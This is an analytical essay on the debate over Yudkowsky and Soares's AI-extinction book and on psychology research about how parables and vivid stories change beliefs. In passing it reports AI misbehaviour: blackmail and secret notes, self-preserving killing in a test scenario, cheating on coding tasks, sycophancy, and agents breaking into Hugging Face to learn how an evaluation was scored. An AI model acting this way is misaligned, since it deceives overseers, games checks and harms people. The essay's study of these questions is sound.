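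Step 4 is harder to defend. The fourth chapter describes a mature AI's preferences as both "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". One reader of another review asked how anyone could know the second if the first is true. Both can be true. You can't predict a lottery's winning numbers, but you can safely predict that your ticket will lose. But a lottery gives every ticket the same chance, while developers deliberately push an AI towards being helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to think this push won't bring the AI's preferences close enough to ours.

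The economist Robin Hanson's objection also depends on how close is close enough. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises the book as claiming that you can predict little from a mind's training about what it will want outside that training. He doubts the extreme version, that you can predict nothing at all. A reader on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, replied that Yudkowsky only means you can't reliably predict the details.

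The bear fat example fits the reader's version. The alien was right that people like fat, sugar and salt, and *And it was surprisingly good* is a first-hand account of trying the dish and enjoying it. The alien guessed wrong about which fatty, sugary food people would choose, but a near miss like that is harmless with food. The argument about AI requires near misses to become disastrous as the AI grows more powerful, and the bear fat example can't show that.

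### Genes and gradient descent

Barnett and his colleagues think evolution is the wrong comparison in any case. Natural selection can change an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which hold far less information than its brain and nothing it learns during its life. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. For each batch of text, it calculates how a small change in each of the network's billions of parameters (the numbers that determine its output) would affect its predictions, then adjusts the parameters to improve those predictions.

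The essay compares evolution to training a program that goes on to train a neural network. Nobody should be surprised if that network has quirks its distant designer didn't foresee, but this is weak evidence about a network that developers train directly. Barnett and his colleagues think gradient descent is more like the way a person learns. You can confidently predict that a child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will grow up to think so too.

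Quintin Pope had used a related difference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argued that human abilities took off when people found a way to pass on large amounts of knowledge that had previously died with the people who learned it. AI developers don't lose a model's knowledge in this way, so he thought the sudden rise of humans was no reason to expect a similar leap in AI.

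LessWrong user S.K., who answered the Mechanize essay point by point, doubts the example of the child because people whose culture condemns extramarital sex have it anyway. The example is also weak because a child is born with a brain that evolution shaped for living among other people, and a neural network doesn't have one.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already addressed the difference between genes and parameters in a supplement page they were finishing in August 2025, three months before the essay appeared. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* accepts that gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, but draws the opposite conclusion from the essay's. It argues that the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, is too small for a complete guide to when lying is safe, and that making people really care about their friends was a simple way to make them look like good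 friends. Gradient descent can instill an enormous number of conversational habits, so it can produce friendly talk without that shortcut. Barnett and his colleagues don't discuss this argument.

But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this, evolution is a less useful guide to AI. It still shows that selecting for one thing *can* produce a creature that wants another, but not how often gradient descent has a similar result, because evolution and gradient descent differ in the respect that the supplement says matters. The same page advises using biological analogies with care.

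A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay gives a better defence of the analogy. Developers can adjust every parameter, but only through a simple rule for scoring the output and a standard rule for updating the network, both of which would easily fit into DNA. Being able to adjust every parameter therefore doesn't give developers fine control over the goals the network develops. But the commenter leaves out the training data, which developers can choose and which contains vastly more information than either rule.

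Much of the training data is human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* doubts that AI motives will be as alien as the book claims, because models learn early what people mean by words like "honesty" and "helpfulness". The supplement replies that you don't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say, so a model can understand friendliness without being friendly. The analogy distinguishes understanding a concept from being motivated by it, but it doesn't show that training will keep the two separate.

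*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes comparing training to selective breeding instead. Unlike natural selection, breeding is guided by someone with a particular trait in mind. This is the same change that made the owl tame in the variation on the sparrows' fable, and it makes the prospects for AI look better for the same reason. Which analogy fits better depends on how much developers can see and select for, so neither analogy can settle how much that is.

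### Whether any observation could count against the theory

The supplement offers evidence from real systems in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. It lists six kinds of misbehaviour:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and left itself secret notes.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
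- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged delusions in some users, a few of whom harmed themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases match what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and his colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and that every item on the list is distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person. S.K. answers that Grok's makers had only told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that almost no human would respond to that instruction by playing MechaHitler.

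The argument doesn't depend on who is right about this, because it requires only that a superintelligence have motives its makers didn't intend. As another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out, a superintelligence with ordinary selfish human motives would also be dangerous.

S.K. thinks ChatGPT flattered people because flattery earned their approval in training. If so, OpenAI got what it trained for but rewarded the wrong thing. S.K.'s summary of the fourth chapter allows for this, because it says that an AI's goals correlate at best with what training reinforced, not with what its makers wanted. But the chapter's title, "You Don't Get What You Train For", makes a stronger claim. It is also a gloomier one, because developers can often predict the effect of a badly chosen reward and choose a better one.

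Barnett and his colleagues object most strongly to how the supplement treats *good* behaviour. The supplement calls language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies repeatedly trained them to sound friendly, and many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly part. Their essay compares this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees that a theory of deep learning can't be tested if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences.

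The comparison with the colleague isn't quite fair, because nobody trained the colleague for months to look generous. But the complaint behind it has some force, because if a result supports a theory, its absence must count against it. Someone might give the alien drives theory a 50% chance, and expect testers to find serious misbehaviour 90% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false. Finding misbehaviour should then raise their estimate to 60%, and finding none should lower it to 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares can't count the six cases in their favour and also treat a clean record as uninformative.

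They can reply that everyday politeness doesn't show that chatbots always behave well. Both theories predict that chatbots will be pleasant to most people most of the time, so the supplement tells readers to look at how models behave in strange and high-pressure conditions. This makes their theory testable, because models that behaved well under every kind of pressure would count against it. But the supplement also warns that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence at all, in which case the six cases wouldn't carry over either.

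A third commenter on the forum thought it silly to demand experiments when a danger follows logically from what people are building. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but step 4 is a claim about what training tends to produce, and establishing it requires evidence about training.

### Reviewers who share the worry

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible*, counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligent AI. Her main complaint is about a premise the book barely mentions, fast takeoff, which is the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. She says Yudkowsky and Soares spend two sentences of their introduction on it. Yet it plays a major part in the Sable story. She thinks their claim that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence also depends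 on it, because with slow progress people could learn from earlier failures.

Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review by saying that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. The supplement defends this position with another story, about people who try to enslave dragons. How slowly the dragons grow makes little difference, because once mature they will "all look at each other and nod and then roast you".

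Barnett and his colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help in taming them. They point out that there are many stages between powerless and unstoppable. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to go through a similar stage, in which people can notice and correct problems. The dragon story assumes that the keepers learn nothing useful about adult dragons from the young ones. The borrowed owlet in the sparrow parable raised the same issue, and the dragon story adds no evidence about it.

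Collier also notes that the book gives a reason to expect strange motives in current AI systems: developers grow them through training and can't write their values in by hand. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he still expected programmers to build AIs by hand. She calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". A conclusion can have more than one good argument for it. But if this one would have been the same however developers made AI, the fact that they grow it adds little support.

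Transformer's reviewer calls the parables "often effective" at conveying the point but "needlessly self-referential", and admires the analogies with evolution. The reviewer also thinks the book includes too little of the growing empirical evidence and doesn't satisfactorily explain why an AI with different goals would exterminate people, given that humans have kept monkeys around. A commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, and that the supplement covers a similar objection about horses.

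Other readers found the stories helpful. Soares's *Eliezer and I wrote a book* quotes an advance endorsement from the actor Stephen Fry, who praises the authors' "brilliant gift for analogy, metaphor and parable" and says it clarifies AI engineering for the general reader. Publishers print only favourable endorsements. A favourable *Book Review* on LessWrong calls the book the best long explanation of the case for new audiences, though its author would say that everyone *probably* dies. Both describe the book's clarity, so they don't contradict Barnett's complaint about evidence.

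S.K. defends the argument but not the style, calling Yudkowsky's love of metaphors "an unfortunate quirk" that makes his arguments look worse than they are. To show that the argument is easy to find, S.K. summarises most chapters in about a sentence each. Plain summaries also appear in Hanson's review and in the *Book Review* from the newsletter Changing Lanes, and all three summaries agree fairly well on what the fourth chapter says. Readers can therefore recover the book's premises, even if doing so takes some effort.

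### Whether AI comes to want anything

In the Changing Lanes summary, the conclusion also requires five premises to be true. An AI must develop preferences, these must conflict with ours, the AI must act on them by trying to eliminate people, it must succeed, and people must be unable to learn from trial and error. If each had a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 59%.

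The reviewer thinks the first premise is the weakest. The book's third chapter supports it with the example of an imagined robotaxi. An AI that has learned one route to the airport is useless in another city, so its makers train it to map any city and plan its own route. According to the review, Yudkowsky and Soares think such flexible problem-solving requires the AI to want to arrive, and that it will eventually want other things. The reviewer thinks an AI could solve such problems without wanting anything. A chess program defends its queen without caring about it, and a navigation system could likewise find its way round a closed road.

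The review also uses a parable to make the point. An adventurer finds a djinn in a sealed vessel, and a sage warns her that it will grant her wishes and then destroy the world. She asks why the djinn must develop desires at all, since water flows downhill without wanting to, and the sage just repeats his warning. This is good mockery, but giving the opposing view to a character with no answer is a familiar trick.

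Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a chess program without any feelings still blocks your attack. A system that plans far enough ahead, and accounts for people switching it off, may stop them whether or not it "really" wants anything. The more useful question in the review is whether general problem-solving produces *persistent* goals, which a system keeps from task to task and protects from change, and the robotaxi example doesn't show that it does.

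When Changing Lanes republished the review, the reviewer added a note about an Anthropic report in which models graded transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when told that a good grade would, although the transcripts were identical. The reviewer concluded that the models were acting on the consequences they expected, which was "not yet a goal" but a move towards one, and changed their view. The models may only have been acting as a merciful grader would, and the result doesn't show that they would pursue the same aim in another task.

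A reader of the republished review pointed to a more striking case, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. They clearly pursued something beyond what OpenAI had authorised, which makes it harder to say that AI systems only respond to inputs. But Barnett and his colleagues had listed gaming the score among the most plausible risks, so the case also supports their forecast, and neither side had to give up its view of what a superintelligence would want.

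### What rests on the alien dialogue

The essay's charge that stories stand in for argument is easiest to test on the alien parable. The table compares what the aliens' dialogue conveys with the fourth chapter's plain statements, as reviewers quote them, and with the supplement.

| What the dialogue conveys | Plain statement | Support apart from the aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting for one thing can produce creatures that want another. | Supplement | Contraception, sweeteners and the short queues at sperm banks |
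| Many motives can fit the same training. | Supplement, with the red barn | Mostly logic, since training scores behaviour |
| Someone who knew what evolution selected for still couldn't have predicted human tastes in detail. | Chapter 4 makes the matching claim about AI. | Little, because nobody was there to try |
| A small mismatch grows when a creature gains new powers. | Supplement, and Soares in his interview | The history of one species |
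| Training an AI is like natural selection in these ways. | Supplement | The six kinds of misbehaviour, whose meaning both sides dispute |

Yudkowsky and Soares also state each of these premises outside the dialogue, and the first two would be just as secure without it. People really did invent contraception, for example. On these points the aliens illustrate an argument, and the essay is wrong to suggest that there is only a metaphor.

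The premise about prediction relies most on the dialogue. Yudkowsky and Soares know how humans turned out, and they decide what the aliens guess. They could have written a cleverer alien who predicted that people's taste for sugar would outlast their need for it and lead them to make sweet things with no food value. The experiment in which laboratory animals ate each other's young is better evidence, because real experts made a prediction and it failed.

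The aliens' dialogue can't support the last premise, the one Barnett and his colleagues attack, because the aliens observe only apes and never see a neural network.

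## How stories change what readers believe

The aliens' dialogue contains no evidence about neural networks, but reading it may still make someone more worried about AI. Psychologists have measured such changes for decades, mostly with short stories, health messages and news features. Their experiments show roughly how much one story changes people's beliefs, and whether knowing it is invented reduces the effect.

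### Transportation

Transportation is a reader's absorption in a story. The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared readers to travellers who go some distance from home and come back slightly changed. Green and Brock (2000) made this idea measurable in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They describe transportation as a state in which attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the story. A transported reader may not notice someone entering the room or think of facts that contradict the story.

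Their scale has fifteen statements, which readers rate from "not at all" to "very much" after finishing the story, for a total between 15 and 105. One statement is "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended." Four are about how vividly readers pictured particular characters or things. Readers who agree that their mind wandered get a lower score.

Green and Brock's main story, "Murder at the Mall", is a nine-page story from a bestselling book about how people die. A student takes her little sister Katie to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs the girl to death. In a version written for comparison, a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle instead. The average transportation score was 74 for the murder version and 62 for the clown version, so what happens in a story affects its score.

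The experimenters then asked about beliefs that the murder suggests but the text never states, such as how common stabbings are. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more transported half thought violence more common, scoring 11.35 against 10.26 on an index of two eight-point questions. They also tended to favour tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Over three experiments with this story, all the belief measures differed in the expected direction.

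Fearful people might find the story more absorbing. To check, Green and Brock asked 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read it, and these earlier beliefs didn't predict how absorbed the students became. That makes the explanation less likely, but a general readiness to go along with a text could still produce both the absorption and the beliefs.

Their fourth experiment is the most relevant to parables because it used a three-page story they call "fable-like". A boy and his dog drift on an ice floe without food. The boy makes a knife but can't bring himself to kill the dog, and the starving dog doesn't attack him. He throws the knife away, and a pilot sees it glinting and rescues them. About 165 students read this story, and 135 others read an unrelated one or nothing. Those who read it agreed slightly more with claims about loyalty than the others did, averaging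 4.75 against 4.50 on a seven-point scale, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

Half the readers also had to look for words too hard for a child of nine or ten. This lowered their transportation from 63.8 to 59.0 and their agreement from 4.86 to 4.65. This result is the best evidence in the paper that absorption causes some of the change in beliefs. But these readers also remembered a little less of the story, and when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a short memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant.

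Some of the claims were about values, such as whether a person should die for their best friend, and others were about facts, such as whether a starving dog stays loyal to its master. The story's writer decided how the dog would behave, so the story is not evidence about real dogs. Green and Brock combined all the claims into one index, so we can't tell from their results how much readers' beliefs about the factual claims changed.

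### Knowing that a story is invented

Green and Brock told some readers that the account of the murder came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream, reported at a conference on dreams. The label did not reliably affect transportation or beliefs.

Many readers forgot the label, however, and about a third of the readers in the third experiment were wrong about whether they had read a true story. Among readers who remembered the label, the results were inconsistent. In the first experiment, those who thought they were reading fiction gave answers about violence that agreed more with the story. In the second, those who thought they were reading news gave answers about psychiatric patients that agreed more with the story.

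Green and Brock made everyone circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading the story about the dog. Only 11 of 165 readers later failed to give the right answer, and the label still made no difference. With about 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it rules out forgetting the label as the main explanation.

Yudkowsky and Soares remind readers of their book that an imagined scene is "just a parable". The reminder is honest, but it probably does little to stop the scene from influencing them. Readers of a fable about sparrows already know that sparrows don't hold meetings. If Green and Brock are right, knowing this doesn't stop the story from affecting their beliefs about the world.

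### Less arguing and more liking

Green and Brock's main suggestion for why absorption changes beliefs is that people who are busy following a story don't stop to argue with it. To test this, they asked readers in the second experiment to go back over "Murder at the Mall" and circle any "false notes" (or "Pinocchios"), meaning parts that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. Highly transported readers circled an average of 4 and the others more than 10.

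People who enjoy thinking hard circled about as many as people who don't, so enjoying it was no protection here. But readers circled only after answering the questions about beliefs, and those who liked the story may by then have been reluctant to criticise it, even if they had argued with it while reading. The experiment had only 69 participants, too few for Green and Brock to test whether the missing objections explained the change in beliefs. A more recent review, Green and Appel (2024), still lists reduced resistance to persuasion among the processes that *may* result from transportation.

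One LessWrong commenter in effect marked a false note in the Outcome Pump story by asking whether the pump's rules would really produce an explosion. Most people who enjoy the story probably don't stop there to compare probabilities.

Characters may matter too. Transported readers liked Katie more, rating her 48 out of 60 in the first experiment, while other readers rated her 43. When Green and Brock tested whether liking her explained the link between transportation and beliefs, it did so for only one belief, that crime doesn't pay. They didn't measure identification, which goes beyond liking because the reader takes on the character's point of view.

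If likable characters do help persuade readers, AI parables vary in how much they use them. Bostrom gives readers a sensible sparrow to side with, while Yudkowsky builds his chess story around Mr. Humman, whom many readers couldn't stand.

Two newer experiments suggest that absorption may not be the main mechanism. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment, the story was about cuts to science funding delaying the participant's appointment with a specialist by 14 months. In the other, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting the participant's daily life. Other participants read a story by an expert or used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

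Writing about their own lives made both risks feel closer to people than the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. It also changed their policy attitudes more than the expert's story did, by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. So making two risks feel closer by similar amounts doesn't necessarily change people's views about them equally.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that most of the change in attitudes was associated with the feeling of closeness, and almost none with transportation alone. This analysis is only suggestive, because the study did not randomly assign people to feel close to a risk, and the statistical model assumed that closeness comes before transportation. Also, the expert's story in the science experiment was about a girl whose cancer was cured, so the two groups thought about rather different things.

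If closeness also matters for parables, the Outcome Pump should persuade people more than the sparrow fable does, because its events happen to "you" rather than to birds.

### Facts picked up from fiction

Stories can also change beliefs that have little to do with the plot. Green and Brock cite earlier work by Gerrig and Deborah Prentice in which readers seemed to absorb false statements from a story, including "mental illness is contagious."

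Prentice, Gerrig and Daniel Bailis followed this up in 1997 with students at two American universities. The students accepted weak, unsupported claims from a story set at the other university, but not from one set at their own. This suggested that people examine a story more carefully when they know its setting. When Christian Wheeler, Green and Brock tried to repeat the result in 1999, fiction again changed beliefs, but familiarity with the setting didn't protect readers. AI researchers therefore can't assume that knowing their field will protect them from unsupported claims in stories about AI.

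Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) gave people stories containing errors about general knowledge, followed by a quiz, and some of the errors turned up as answers. Warning people beforehand that the stories might contain mistakes made little difference, but having them flag each mistake as they read did reduce the number of wrong answers. A reader who wants protection from a parable may therefore have to mark claims that seem false while reading, because a general resolution to be careful is probably not enough.

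A story's effect on beliefs can also grow over time. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) tested beliefs immediately after people read a fictional story and again two weeks later, and found a larger effect at the later test. One explanation is that people forget the source of a claim sooner than the claim itself. This was a single experiment, so it doesn't show that every story becomes more persuasive with time.

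The same thing could happen to readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A few weeks after finishing the book, they might remember that AI systems reason in raw numbers instead of words, but forget that this came from the story about Sable. That could happen even to readers who rejected the book's conclusion.

### How large the effects are

Chance can skew the result of a single experiment, so meta-analyses pool many of them. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, report a correlation of .17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it, from 37 studies with 7,376 people. The correlation was .19 for attitudes, .17 for intentions and .23 for behaviour, though only five studies measured behaviour.

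A correlation of .17 is small but not trivial. If half the people in a study read a story, and half of everyone in the study ended up holding the belief it suggests, about 58 or 59 of every 100 readers would hold that belief, compared with 41 or 42 of every 100 non-readers. Braddock and Dillard also checked whether fiction and fact differ in their effects and got mixed results, so Green and Brock's finding about labels is plausible but unsettled.

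Stories about health are less persuasive. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 25 studies with 9,330 people, found an overall correlation of .063, which would make the split about 53 to 47. The effect was statistically significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones, and most AI risk parables are printed. Still, printed stories may have a small effect rather than none, and "Murder at the Mall" and the story about the dog were also printed.

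These figures don't show whether stories persuade better than arguments, because a good argument would also change readers' minds. *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment*, a meta-analysis that also pools direct comparisons, suggests that stories may be only slightly more persuasive than other messages, but treats the evidence as inconclusive. It did find that stories had sizeable effects, which were still detectable weeks later. In fourteen experiments that followed people over time, a single story affected attitudes and intentions more than a single non-narrative message did, both immediately and later, but the two changed beliefs equally.

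Studies comparing stories with statistics have had mixed results. Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. They think this is because beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thinking, and intentions more on feeling. Traci Freling and colleagues (2020) found that which is more persuasive depends on how emotionally involved people are. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people faced something like a severe threat to their own health, and statistics were more persuasive when less was at stake.

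These two results give no clear prediction for AI risk. A parable about AI is mostly meant to change a belief, which favours statistics. Human extinction is about as severe as a threat can be, which favours stories, but many people don't feel that it threatens them personally. The stories in such comparisons are also usually about a patient or a customer who could be real. Bostrom's sparrow story doesn't describe anything that happened, so a reader has even less reason to weigh it against numbers.

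### Vividness without a story

Parables tend to be vivid, but a statement can be vivid without telling a story. You can say that a disease will kill one person in 50,000, or that it will kill one person in a packed football stadium. The second version is more vivid, but it gives the same evidence and has no plot.

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found surprisingly little support for the common assumption that vivid messages persuade better. A later meta-analysis by Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola (2016) found that vividness does help persuasion on average. The experiments available in 1982 were small and could easily have missed a modest effect.

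Readers can also easily mistake a message that held their attention for one that changed their minds. Allan Crossman wrote that the pebble story hit him harder than Yudkowsky's earlier posts, but he was describing how it felt to read. He may not have believed the conclusion any more firmly than before.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found a similar gap between feelings and beliefs. In this preregistered experiment, American parents received letters about climate change that an AI system had written as if from the future. The experimenters concluded that such messages have clear limits even when they increase emotional engagement, and that vivid emotion may not be enough to make a distant problem feel close. They also warned that such letters can seem artificial or exaggerated, which might make readers trust them less.

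Vividness may have more effect on what people talk about. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, a humanities scholar praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. They make the dangers of advanced AI very easy to discuss, the scholar said, but that doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. (Imagining an event can also make it seem more probable, which is a separate effect.)

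### From nine pages to one

Bostrom's sparrow fable takes up about a page. It seems natural to expect longer stories to absorb people more, but Green and Brock's own measurements don't support this. They gave several stories to students at Ohio State University, with these average scores:

| Story | Pages | Transportation |
|---|---|---|
| "The Sniper", a classic about a man who unknowingly shoots his brother | 10 | 74 |
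| "Murder at the Mall" | 9 | 70 to 75 |
| "Two Were Left", the story of the boy and his dog | 3 | 61 |
| "The Fisherman", in which an outcast saves others from a storm | 8 | 61 |
| "The Kidnapping", written for experiments | 20 | 60 |
| "The Raven", from a mystery magazine | 20 | 59 |

The three-page story did as well as the two that were nearly seven times as long. A classic and an excerpt from a bestseller scored best, so good writing probably matters more than length, at least for stories of three pages or more. This evidence isn't firm, because there were only six stories and they differed in many other ways.

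AI parables also differ from all six in ways that could weaken transportation, one of which is realism. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green had 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity's reunion, and those who found the story more realistic were more transported. Pebblesorters and talking sparrows are not realistic. But "realistic" can also mean that characters act as such characters would, and the elder sparrow's excuse for putting off a difficult job is believable. And the students who thought the murder was only a doctor's dream were as absorbed as the others.

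The moral could make a bigger difference. "Murder at the Mall" doesn't argue that malls are dangerous, so nothing prompts readers to argue back. A parable is obviously meant to teach something, so its readers may start looking for the weak point at once. Yudkowsky often stops the story to explain its lesson, which should make it even less absorbing. But the explanation also gives readers something they can check, so a less absorbing parable may be a better way to argue.

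For these reasons, results from longer fiction probably overstate how much a one-page fable changes beliefs through absorption alone. They provide little evidence about its other possible effects, such as helping readers understand or remember an argument.

### Experiments on AI risk messages

Some recent experiments have tested messages about AI risk directly. The largest are the three reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about existential risks from AI, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

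Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The evidence from a ten-point version of the question was weaker and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent evidence that it does, and people remained more concerned about immediate harms whichever headlines they had read. One experiment suggested that existential headlines made those harms seem less serious, but the next did not confirm this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that this is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that funding and regulators' attention could still shift.

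Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, as stories do when they turn AI systems into characters, changes people's views of it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they surveyed 815 people before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. Some read that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording had little or no effect on people's views of AI, including whether humans might lose control of it, although wording had strongly affected philosophers who had to choose between disaster programmes.

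A fifth group read articles that warned of catastrophe, including one that said AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their views shifted substantially, and they began to describe AI in more human terms. So the warnings had a much larger effect than the choice of verbs. This doesn't answer the objection that parables anthropomorphize AI, because Hou and colleagues changed only the wording of neutral articles, whereas the owl and Mink have desires that drive the plot.

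The closest thing to a contest between a vivid scenario and plain exposition is a survey of 111 AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave each of them one of four passages at random:

- an explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell;
- an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
- a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner;
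- a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and neither were the differences between passages. Readers rated Russell's explanation the most convincing. One expert complained that a passage contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

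Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so Field could easily have missed an effect of the usual size. Experts may also be harder to persuade than the public. In the experiment on science funding, people who knew little about the subject changed their attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations more than those who read the expert's story, but the difference was close to zero for better-informed people. If the same holds for AI, parables will affect newcomers most, and newcomers are the least able to check them.

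Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They support this with message tests, but some of the researchers work for organisations that try to influence public opinion about AI, so independent tests would be more convincing.

None of these experiments compared a parable with the same argument in plain prose. The headlines about existential risk weren't stories, and Aschenbrenner and Russell made different arguments. A direct test would give one group the sparrow fable, a second group a page of prose with the same premises and conclusion, and a third an unrelated page. The experimenters would ask everyone about AI on the same day and again two weeks later. They would also ask them to state the argument, to see whether the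 fable had helped anyone understand it.

Such a test would have to be large. If the fable's effect were a tenth of a standard deviation larger than the prose's, the experimenters would need nearly 1,600 people in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi's biggest experiment had about 1,200 in each group.

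## How far a reader should discount a vivid story

Adding details to a story can make it seem more probable, although each detail can only make the story less probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this error the conjunction fallacy. A reader of AI risk parables has to correct for it and for a few related errors, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how large the corrections should be.

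### Details that seem to add probability

A conjunction is a claim that two or more things are all true. It can't be more probable than any one of them. For example, every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so a person can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller.

That example comes from the psychologists' best-known experiment. They described Linda as 31, outspoken and very bright, and said she had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Some of them may have assumed that a plain "bank teller" was not a feminist. So the psychologists gave another group the wording "a bank teller whether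 or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

The same thing happens with forecasts. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked students about events that might happen in 1983. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and gave an average of 2.2%. Another group estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake that *caused* such a flood, and gave 3.1%.

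Professional forecasters did no better. At a conference in Istanbul that July, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension at 0.47%, more than three times as high. Each forecaster saw only one version, so, as Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, nobody in the first group could have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion. He then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

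Tversky and Kahneman think people find it easier to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together. A break in relations seems quite likely *after* an invasion of Poland, and this raises their estimate for the whole sequence. A reader of Bostrom's fable could make the same mistake. A flock that has already raised a wild owl will probably lose some sparrows, but it is less likely that a flock will both raise an owl and lose sparrows to it.

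Motives have a similar effect. Students ranked it more likely that a businessman under investigation had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed one at all. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive tends to make an act seem more likely if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely itself, and isn't the first thing that comes to mind. Mink's taste for artificial conversation partners neatly explains why it kills everyone, and few readers would have thought of it themselves.

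Statistical training helps somewhat. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake about Linda when they rated both statements, compared with 82% of undergraduates. But doctors who ranked the likely symptoms of a patient made the same kind of mistake 91% of the time, so knowing a subject well isn't enough to prevent it.

### Imagining an outcome and listing its causes

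Picturing an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 students were asked, before the 1976 American presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to explain the victory as well made no further difference, so they apparently didn't need to find reasons for it.

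In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. So imagining an outcome can change people's answers to one question without changing their answers to a closely related one.

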